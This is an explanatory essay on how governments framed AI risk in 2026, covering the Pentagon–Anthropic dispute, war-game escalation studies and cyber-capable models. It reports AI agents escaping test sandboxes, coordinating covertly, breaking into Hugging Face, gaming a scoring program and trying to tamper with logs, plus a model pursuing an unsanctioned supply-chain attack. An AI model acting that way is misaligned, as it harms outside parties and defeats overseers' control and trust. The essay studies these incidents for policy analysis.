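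Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

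The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do business with the company. On March 4 Anthropic received formal notice. That morning Michael, who two days earlier had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said "I think we are very close here."

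### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The law before Judge Lin in California defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On March 26 she temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's ban, CBS News reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. On April 8 the appeals court in Washington, which was considering the other law, refused to suspend the Pentagon's action. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against interference with how the military obtains AI during a war.

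At a hearing in Washington in May, Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas was more worried about the future. He said everyone knew that, whatever the current Claude was like, the Pentagon would need a new model within three months, and it would be "totally different."

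Contractors received contradictory orders. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems by September 1, or risk losing their Pentagon business. But the government's lawyers had earlier told Lin's court that the designation at issue there would not stop contractors from using Claude on other work, or even as a tool for writing national security software, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In August the Air Force reversed itself and told contractors to "stand by," but a Pentagon official called the reprieve temporary and said the order to remove Anthropic still applied across the department.

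On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them and had denied it a fair process. The government had offered no evidence that Anthropic could access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin said the Pentagon was free to buy AI from someone else.

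The Washington court ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). On this view, the Pentagon designated the company because it refused contract terms, not because of what it said in public. Reason made the same distinction in its headline, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

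On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026) objected in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. The case was still open in November, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it.

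For now, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic under the law that the Washington court considered, but not under the other law. The exclusion is largely complete. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon was about to move its last classified work off Claude. The exception was the National Security Agency, which still had permission to use Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for hacking, on an "experimental" basis. One former official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament."

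### The frames in the dispute

| Argument | Who made it | Frame | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons | Anthropic | Brittleness | The Pentagon could test each weapon itself |
| AI could turn lawful data into mass surveillance | Anthropic | Misuse, by the government | A private company was setting a limit that Congress had not |
| A supplier's terms put troops at risk and usurp military command | Trump and Hegseth | Race, with an appeal to civilian authority | The Pentagon could switch suppliers without a ban |
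| Anthropic might secretly alter Claude or disable it | Michael | Misuse, by the supplier | Lin found no evidence of a plan, or of access to installed models |
| An overly restricted model might shut down in the middle of an operation | Hegseth, with Katsas agreeing | Brittleness | The two disputed limits were in the contract, not in the software |

The last argument comes from Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), which quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of such a shutdown. Both sides said they were worried about unreliable AI. Anthropic thought this was a reason for limits, but the Pentagon thought the limits made AI less reliable.

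The Pentagon feared losing control to a supplier. Loss of control to a machine, the danger most associated with companies like Anthropic, hardly came up. The Pentagon's fear was closer to what the 2012 directive meant by loss of control, which was the wrong people taking over a weapon.

Katsas's concern about future models makes technical sense. IARPA's research on hidden triggers found that inspectors can't be certain a model is clean, and the Pentagon wanted a new model every few months. But the same concern applies to every supplier, and it is a reason to run the tests that Hegseth had listed as blockers in January. Hegseth could answer that accepting the risk of accidental flaws doesn't mean accepting the risk of deliberate sabotage, but an office that has cut back its testing will find it hard to tell the two apart.

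### A false report about a Chinese ship

On September 18, 2026, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. An analyst had asked a chatbot a question, and its answer had ended up in the report, which looked like any other. The error was found before anyone boarded the ship.

This was an ordinary case of brittleness. A language model produces likely text, so when it lacks a fact it can make up a plausible one. The failure did not require the model to resist anyone or an enemy to tamper with it. People were involved at every stage, so a rule requiring a human in the loop would not have helped much by itself.

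The format probably caused much of the damage. American intelligence agencies require analysts to describe their sources and say how confident they are. Readers therefore assume that someone has done that work when they see a report in the usual format, but a chatbot can copy the format without doing any of it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a report's value depends on its source. Suppose officials think there is a 1 percent chance that a ship carries contraband, or odds of 1 to 99. A sound report that is 20 times more likely to appear if the contraband is there than if it isn't raises the odds to 20 to 99, or about 17 percent. A second, independent report of the same quality raises them to 400 to 99, or about 80 percent, which might be enough to justify boarding the ship. But if a chatbot made up the claim in both reports, the chance is still 1 percent, even though the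 reports look the same from the outside.

False reports about Chinese ships predate the use of chatbots. In 1993 American officials accused a container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. It spent weeks at sea under American surveillance before inspectors in Saudi Arabia opened the cargo and found none. A boarding in 2026 would not necessarily have led to war, either. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane and the Chinese pilot was killed, but the two governments settled the matter in less than two weeks.

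So the chance of a catastrophe was probably small. But both countries have nuclear weapons, so a mistake of a kind chatbots routinely make could have led to one. CNN's account doesn't show that the January strategy caused the error, but giving three million people access to chatbots creates many more chances to repeat it.

### Language models in simulated crises

Besides the danger of chatbots supplying false facts, researchers have studied what happens when language models recommend what to do next. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. A version of GPT-4 without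 the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm escalated the most, which suggests that even imperfect alignment helped limit escalation.

That experiment had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with the scenario's details and how the researchers set up the simulation.

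The problem persists in newer models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three of them against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The games were designed around nuclear confrontation, so that figure is weak evidence of how often a real AI adviser would recommend a strike. It is more worrying that one model was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, because real crises have deadlines too.

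Elbaum and Panter (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They repeated an earlier study's war game with two simple, non-technical interventions of the kind a user could make by changing the instructions. Escalation fell substantially throughout the game. They argued that calls to restrict language models in national security were therefore premature, because agencies would use the models anyway and could learn to manage them.

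Their result is good evidence that the tendency to escalate can be changed, but weaker evidence that the Pentagon has the problem under control. If a few sentences can make a model less likely to escalate, other sentences, or a deadline, may reverse the effect, and someone has to test the instructions on each new model. Advice that is less escalatory also isn't always better, since a country sometimes needs to stand firm. And an instruction to be cautious would have done little about the false report on the Chinese ship, because any adviser, human or machine, would have started from the same wrong facts.

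## April to December 2026: capable hackers, failed containment and the government's response

In January Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly on AI was the greater danger. By mid-June, the same administration had asked companies to let it examine their most capable models before release, and had forced one company to withdraw two such models. Officials acted because AI had become good at breaking into computers, whereas arguments about AGI had not led to anything similar.

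Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did the most to change officials' minds, shortly after the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk. In April, it became the first model to beat a small test network that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to measure hacking skill. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the administration's approach shifted as Mythos showed officials how fast AI could find weaknesses across computer networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the alarm.

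A model that hacks is much easier for a government to deal with than the prospect of AGI. Officials don't first have to agree on what intelligence is or when machines will have it. The NSA employs people who can tell whether a software flaw is real and show a skeptical official a working break-in.

### The June order

Framing AI as a race weakened the order but did not stop it. In May, Trump postponed a White House ceremony because he feared that a similar policy could dull America's technological edge, Newsday reported. He signed a milder version less than two weeks later, on June 2, O'Brien (2026) noted in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. Industry had complained of overregulation, and the final order asks companies for 30 days of access to new models, down from 90 in an earlier outline.

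The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) defines a dangerous model differently than Biden's 2023 order did.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Large general-purpose models that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or evading human control | Models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold |
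| Who draws the line | The Commerce Department, with an interim limit of 10²⁶ operations | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
| What companies do | Report on training, security and safety tests | Give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners get the model |
| Compulsory | Yes | No |

Trump's June order covers only hacking, one of the three dangers in Biden's order, so it would not apply to a model that was poor at hacking but skilled at deceiving its developers. Its test is still better in one respect, because the NSA can measure hacking ability directly, while Biden's drafters had to use computing power as a rough proxy for danger.

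Most news accounts described the 30 days as access before public release. The order counts them back from the model's release to "other trusted partners," chosen with the government's help, who would themselves get early access. The point of the delay is to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws in software that banks and hospitals use, and that the owners fix half of the remaining flaws every 20 days. The number left after 30 days is

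1,000 × 0.5^(30/20) ≈ 354

and after 90 days it is about 44. The shorter delay leaves eight times as many open. But a longer delay helps only while attackers lack an equally good model. If a competitor releases one after 60 days, about 125 flaws remain at that point, and holding the first model back for another month achieves nothing.

Fixing flaws also takes people and coordination. Trump told the Treasury to work with the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could share the work of finding flaws and distributing patches. He also wanted to recruit more cybersecurity specialists through the Tech Force, a program that had hired only ten people by late May.

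Officials presented all this as misuse of AI, with the AI race as background. A White House fact sheet described the order as an example of American leadership in "innovation and cybersecurity" and listed it after Trump's cancellation of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" AI policies. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### Export controls on two models

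On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a license where others may not. Anthropic would need a license before letting any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, use its newest models, Mythos and Fable. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government had never before extended export controls to AI models and access to them in this way.

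It is hard to check the nationality of everyone who uses an online service. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order stating that nothing in its section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a licensing requirement. Defense One described the order as forbidding agencies to require licenses, but this wording only prevents the section from being used as authority for such a requirement, which left Lutnick free to use export law.

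Officials gave two main reasons for the controls, neither of which involved a model acting on its own. The first was misuse by rival states. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). The second was the company's conduct. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said that Anthropic had responded recklessly to problems with its release and had been unwilling to address the government's concerns.

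Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after a review with Anthropic. In the announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. In export law, diversion means that goods reach someone other than the approved user.

Security may not have been the only motive. The administration was already in court with Anthropic, and the controls applied only to that company. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. The June order had just given the NSA and several other agencies 60 days to work out how to judge such models, but Lutnick acted without waiting for them.

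However, the controls lasted only 18 days, which makes them less likely to have been punishment for a company that the Pentagon was trying to exclude permanently. OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with the government, also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. A Lawfare analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice. By early November, The Information reported, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders could not judge how consistently officials applied it.

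In 2024 Gladstone AI had called for licensing because of the risks of weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Gregory Allen had thought Washington extremely unlikely to outlaw large training runs without an outside shock. The government never restricted training, but after Mythos it quickly found a way to hold back finished models using powers it already had.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

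Officials designed both June measures with malicious people in mind. A month later, AI agents broke into an outside company's systems without being told to.

From July 7 to July 13, about 1,200 OpenAI agents took a test of hacking skill. Each ran in its own sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program away from other computers. But the agents communicated through an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what happened. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

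The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, partly by trying to tamper with logs.

Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone had behaved in much the same way, and defense experts found that story reassuring in 2023 because testers would catch such behavior in a simulation. But in July 2026 the agents did the damage during a test. Testing protects the outside world only if the system can't escape the test environment, and this test measured the skill the agents needed to escape.

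An engineer could fairly call this brittleness, because the scoring could be exploited, the sandboxes didn't fully contain the agents, and both faults can be fixed. It also resembled loss of control, since the agents were acting outside human direction and it isn't clear that people could reliably stop them. The activity went on for days, and on July 19, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quoted, five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers and change the test's settings. This was still far from a catastrophe, since the agents were apparently only trying to get better scores.

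On August 4 OpenAI made another disclosure, this one about cyber evaluations that outside organizations had run with its models. According to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026), OpenAI's Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton then told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security" and promised a public technical account.

### Breach, negligence or loss of control

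Afterward, each speaker's description of the problem depended a good deal on what that speaker could do about it. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot," but its staff proposed better security as the remedy. The White House worked with companies on safety measures that it kept secret, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc," while technology companies pitched ideas that would preserve their federal contracts.

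California treated the matter as negligence. It sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A court can decide whether the company took reasonable care, a familiar legal question, without deciding whether AI might one day escape human control.

Others did describe the incidents as loss of control. Garrison Lovely argued in TIME that they vindicated people who had said AI systems were unpredictable and would become more dangerous as they became more capable. He wanted the United States to ban training runs larger than those that had produced the escaped models and to seek an agreement with China that each side could verify. He also wanted companies to disclose the models they were using internally, which was sensible because the incident took place before any product reached the public.

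Trump's June order fits these incidents badly because it assumes that a person intends the harm. He had told prosecutors to pursue anyone who "utilizes AI" to get into a computer illegally, including people who employ AI agents to do it. OpenAI was running the agents but had not asked them to enter Hugging Face, so investigators had to look for the motive in the agents' own reasoning.

### Emil Michael's June and September remarks

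Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for both adopting AI and waiving rules that slow its adoption, spoke about the dangers of AI twice in 2026. On June 4 he said he was concerned about the "cyber weapons" that companies were releasing, such as Mythos. He said companies had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' "weaponization potential" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

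Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, wrote in a post that people inside the industry believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade." He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing toward AI that improves itself, and the post drew more than 150 million views. At a defense industry conference on September 10, Michael responded that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He thought the post had simply collected existing fears about data centers and change, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026).

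Michael accepted the risk of misuse and dismissed loss of control. He could defend the distinction on the evidence, since AI-assisted hacking was already happening, while the end of humanity was only a prediction. A post's popularity is also no evidence that it is true. But he spoke two months after the Hugging Face break-in and two weeks after the investigators' report, so there was also a real incident to discuss. Coxon had also warned of systems that could "hack anything," a concern similar to Michael's own in June, though they disagreed about whether such a system needs a human attacker.

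Michael thought the free market, cooperation across the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the dangers. Cooperation may well help, but the market is a weaker answer to Coxon, who complained that competition was driving companies to take the risk.

His two positions are easier to understand as a view about whose use of AI models companies may restrict. He wants companies to stop criminals and foreign spies from misusing their models, but he insists that the Pentagon be able to use those models "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way," as he put it in September. The risk of misuse by outsiders doesn't weaken that demand, but if the models themselves might not stay under control, the military would have a reason to accept limits on its own use.

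The White House took a similar position on September 29. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, it presented its "super intelligence" executive order together with an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Some critics of the Pentagon also wanted less talk of extinction. Sam Biddle argued in The Intercept on September 28 that such talk distracts people from military AI.

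A busy legislator may put off the question of whether one program should recommend targets, because it looks minor next to the survival of humanity. But armed forces can kill people by mistake without superintelligence. Ten days before Biddle's article, CNN had reported the false intelligence about a Chinese ship. Two days after the article, Hegseth gave a speech at Quantico, and Defense One's report on it described his plans for an "Autonomous Warfare Command." The legal analysts Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) had warned in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that Congress was starting to regulate the military's use of AI but leaving important gaps in the protection of civilians.

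However, the positions taken in this dispute don't fit the argument that talk of extinction crowds out concern about weapons. If it did, one would expect officials who dismiss such talk to worry more about weapons, but Michael wanted less fear of catastrophe and fewer limits on military AI. Anthropic, whose leaders and former staff have done much to spread fears of catastrophe, was the supplier that refused to let the Pentagon use its model in autonomous weapons.

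The two problems are also technically similar. An agent that ignores the limits of a test to get a higher score could ignore the limits of a military operation for a similar reason, and the Pentagon is building agents to help run battles. Methods for detecting this behavior would be useful in both settings.

Biddle's point is stronger when applied to laws than to attention. A ban on very large training runs would not protect a family living near a wrongly chosen target, because existing models are already capable enough to choose targets. Addressing both mistaken targeting and the risks of larger models would therefore take two sets of rules.

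### The December cryptography warnings

On December 2, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to new encryption standards. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had told the government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

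They also said there was no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency agreed about that while confirming that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record. An urgent warning about a threat that is not immediate sounds contradictory, but it follows from how long different secrets have to last. An opponent can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, once the method of breaking them becomes practical. The mathematician Michele Mosca put this as a rule of thumb. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the years it will take to switch to better encryption, and z the years until an opponent can break the old kind. There is a problem if

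x + y > z

Suppose an opponent needs ten years to turn the weakness into a working attack, and the switch takes three. The details of a card payment might matter for only one year, so even a payment made just before the switch would stop mattering by year four, well before the attack works. But a spy's identity might have to stay secret for 25 years, so every message about the spy that an opponent records before the switch will become readable while it still matters. Finishing the switch in one year instead of three can't protect messages already sent, but it prevents the opponent from collecting two more years of readable messages.

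The replacement standards also have to be secure. Days earlier, Anthropic had published an internal model's separate results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of these standards. One was a new attack. A review panel of cryptographers found that the attack did not break the American standards, though they expected it to improve. On December 3, the US standards agency said it remained confident in the American standards.

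Officials again used the misuse frame, treating the weaknesses as something an adversary could exploit, although AI had discovered them and nobody had yet misused them. The NSA breaks other countries' encryption as well as protecting America's, so it had a reason to keep the weaknesses secret, but it chose to warn the networks it defends. The episode is decent evidence for Michael's belief in cooperation, since two competing companies reported to the government though no law required it. However, cooperation worked here in a case where the companies and the state both wanted the weaknesses fixed.

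### What Congress proposed

Lawmakers tried to put much of their response into the annual defense authorization act because Congress treats it as a bill that must pass. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the previous year's act, many of them meant to speed up adoption. The 2026 proposals covered all four frames.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main frame |
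|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require certain developers to be able to shut their systems down | Loss of control |
| Representative Harrigan's AGI preparedness amendment | Have the Pentagon plan for AGI and senior officers study alignment and control | Race and loss of control |
| House subcommittee draft, section 1501 | Set up a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Brittleness and misuse |
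| House subcommittee draft, section 1512 | Create a framework for deploying AI models rapidly | Race |
| Senator Mark Kelly's provision | Keep people in authority over the use of lethal force | Brittleness |
| Bipartisan Senate bill of October | Require reports from large AI contractors and give them voluntary guidance | Brittleness |

The kill-switch bill responds most directly to the summer's incidents, but an off switch would have solved only part of the problem. Developers would also need monitoring good enough to notice that agents are misbehaving, because a switch that works in one minute is of little use if the agents have already been coordinating for six days. Nor can a switch shut down a copy of a model running on someone else's computers.

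The incident reporting program in the draft by a House Armed Services Committee subcommittee might do more than a test office could, because patterns are easier to find in incidents collected from everywhere than in one office's own records. The draft put the program in the same part of the bill as the framework for rapid deployment, so the subcommittee evidently did not think it had to choose between them.

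The Senate concentrated on weapons. In June Kelly added his provision to the Senate's version of the bill to preserve human authority over an AI-assisted kill chain (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," but the Pentagon wrote the directive and can rewrite it. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute, so even a vaguely worded law on human authority would be harder to bypass than the directive. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged negotiators to include strong limits in the final act.

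The October bill would extend oversight to commercial frontier models that the Pentagon already uses (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Some senators had also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Competing companies that agree to delay their products can look like a cartel, so an exemption might make it easier for them to slow down together. It might also help them protect their profits, so its wording would have to distinguish between these uses.

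Smith (2026) noted in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Armed Services Committee released the negotiated text on December 8. The research and testing title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) treats AI mostly as equipment that has to work. Section 226 sets autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, and section 234 creates a pilot program on automated tools for protecting the data in AI systems. No heading in that title mentions AGI or loss of control, but this is little evidence about the House proposals, because Congress usually puts rules for AI models in a later title on cyberspace.

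The same title contains more on testing than Hegseth's January strategy did. Section 217 covers regional test hubs and a shared repository for test and evaluation, and section 218 is meant to improve an alternative testing route for selected programs. Section 212 concerns the deputy directors of the operational testing office, whose staff Hegseth had cut deeply in 2025, and the availability of the office's annual reports. Section 223 changes the advisory role of JASON, whose scientists had played down general AI in 2017.

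## Britain and China, 2017 to 2026

Britain and China have faced the same technology as the United States, and sometimes the same models. If the technology alone determined how officials describe AI risk, all three governments should have described it in similar ways at about the same time. If institutions matter more, the three countries' defense ministries should describe it similarly, and so should their security services. Comparing three countries can rule out the simplest explanations but can't settle the question, especially since their officials read one another's documents.

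### Britain gives loss of control an office

The British government said in its National AI Strategy of September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. In November 2023 it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the United States and China both signed the resulting declaration. The House of Lords Library quotes the declaration's warning about "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent." President Biden had included evasion of human control in a definition in his executive order that same week, but the Bletchley declaration gave loss of control the same prominence as misuse.

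Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. The institute is part of the science ministry, but it grew out of a task force whose advisers included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, and it works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute therefore brought together people from secret intelligence and people worried about alignment. Biden's 2024 memorandum, by contrast, assigned hacking and weapons to specialist security agencies and left "system autonomy" to America's civilian institute alone.

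On February 14, 2025, ministers renamed the British body the AI Security Institute, to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications." They said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and they gave it a new team on criminal misuse. In the institute's review of the year, Beaumont called this a "clearer, more focused remit." Four months after the renaming, Commerce Secretary Lutnick left both rights and autonomy out of his list of duties for the American center. The British institute kept autonomy in its remit. According to the House of Lords Library, it has one team working on alignment and another on control, meaning procedures that stop an AI system from undermining human oversight even if it tries to.

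The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists the research that followed its renaming. Within a month, the institute had described its plans for technical work on misuse and loss of control. Later in 2025 it released a test of whether models can copy themselves and compared ten ways of detecting a model that deliberately underperforms. By February 2026 it and its partners had raised £27 million for alignment research and chosen the first 60 projects. These publications are better evidence of the institute's priorities than its new name, though they don't show how it divided its budget.

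In 2026, during a routine hacking test by the AI Security Institute, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations." On October 1 the institute described how it was making its test environments more secure. Three weeks later it published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. The institute thus treated the incident as both an engineering fault and a failure of alignment, which it could do because it employed people who worked on each.

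### MI5 names the risk

On October 16, 2025, Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. The introduction to the text reprinted in Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025) describes near-record numbers of terrorism investigations and fast-growing threats from states. On AI, McCallum began with misuse. Insurance Journal (2025) reported him saying that terrorists were using AI for propaganda and to scout targets, and that states were using it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyberattacks.

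McCallum then said that MI5 also had to consider "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control." Biden's executive order had used nearly the same words, but it had not specified, as McCallum did, that the AI systems themselves might do the evading. He said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and that AI might never "mean" harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. The Independent (2025) reported that British spies had begun work on the problem, though McCallum did not describe the work.

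The House of Lords Library, drawing on an international scientific report, describes two routes to losing control, and the speech concerned only one of them. In the active route, a system works against the people supervising it, either because someone designed it to or because its goals went wrong. In the passive route, people stop supervising properly because the system is too fast or too opaque, or because they trust it too much. The Patriot crews of 2003 fit the passive route well. American rules on human judgment and operator training deal mainly with this route, which the Pentagon can discuss without supposing that a machine might resist.

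The Pentagon has an obvious reason to avoid discussing the active route to loss of control, because doing so would strengthen the case for the suppliers' limits that it rejects. MI5 also uses AI, but its public role is to warn about threats. McCallum's warning did not require him to cancel a weapon, and he did not ask for money or legislation.

A duty to warn can't fully explain the difference between the two countries, because American intelligence agencies also publish a yearly threat assessment, and press accounts of the 2026 edition emphasize adversaries who use AI, not AI that escapes human control. National politics probably explains much of it. McCallum was repeating a concern that his government had endorsed at Bletchley and was paying an institute to study. An American official who gave the same speech that October would have contradicted the vice president, who had dismissed "hand-wringing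 about safety."

Britain's defense ministry describes AI risk much more like the Pentagon does. Its November 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, is mostly about making systems reliable and deciding who is responsible for them. The departments that buy weapons talked about reliability in both countries, while the agencies that issue warnings followed their governments' differing positions.

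Talking about the risk also committed Britain to little. The speech prompted a short debate in the House of Lords, scheduled for January 8, 2026, on keeping advanced AI controllable. A minister had said in December that loss of control "warrants close attention." Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government still had not published a bill when the House of Lords Library prepared its briefing for the debate.

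### The December 2026 hacking result

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended test network in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to carry out the attack.

The institute then built harder networks in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

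Twelve successes are enough to exclude luck. If the model's true success rate on this network were 78 percent, it would win twelve times in a row only about 5 percent of the time, because

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

The true rate is therefore probably higher. However, it applies only to this network, and the test was in some ways easier than a real attack. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

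The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

This advice concerns misuse, and American officials had reacted to Mythos in a similar way. Once a model had been shown to break into networks, the two governments' cyber agencies described the problem alike, whatever their politicians had said about safety. Hacking is the best example for the view that institutions frame AI risks according to what the technology can do. The advice also applies whoever the attacker is, since a patched server keeps out a criminal's AI agent and one that has escaped human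 control equally well.

### China's 2017 plan and the meaning of "controllable"

China's 2017 AI plan contains a good deal about safety, although American officials read it mainly for its target dates. The State Council, China's cabinet, wanted AI development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable." It called for security monitoring and early warning, and for rules to hold designers accountable and supervise how people used AI. It expected China to have ways of assessing and controlling AI security by 2025. It told officials to concentrate in the near term on AI's effect on jobs, and in the longer term on its effect on social ethics.

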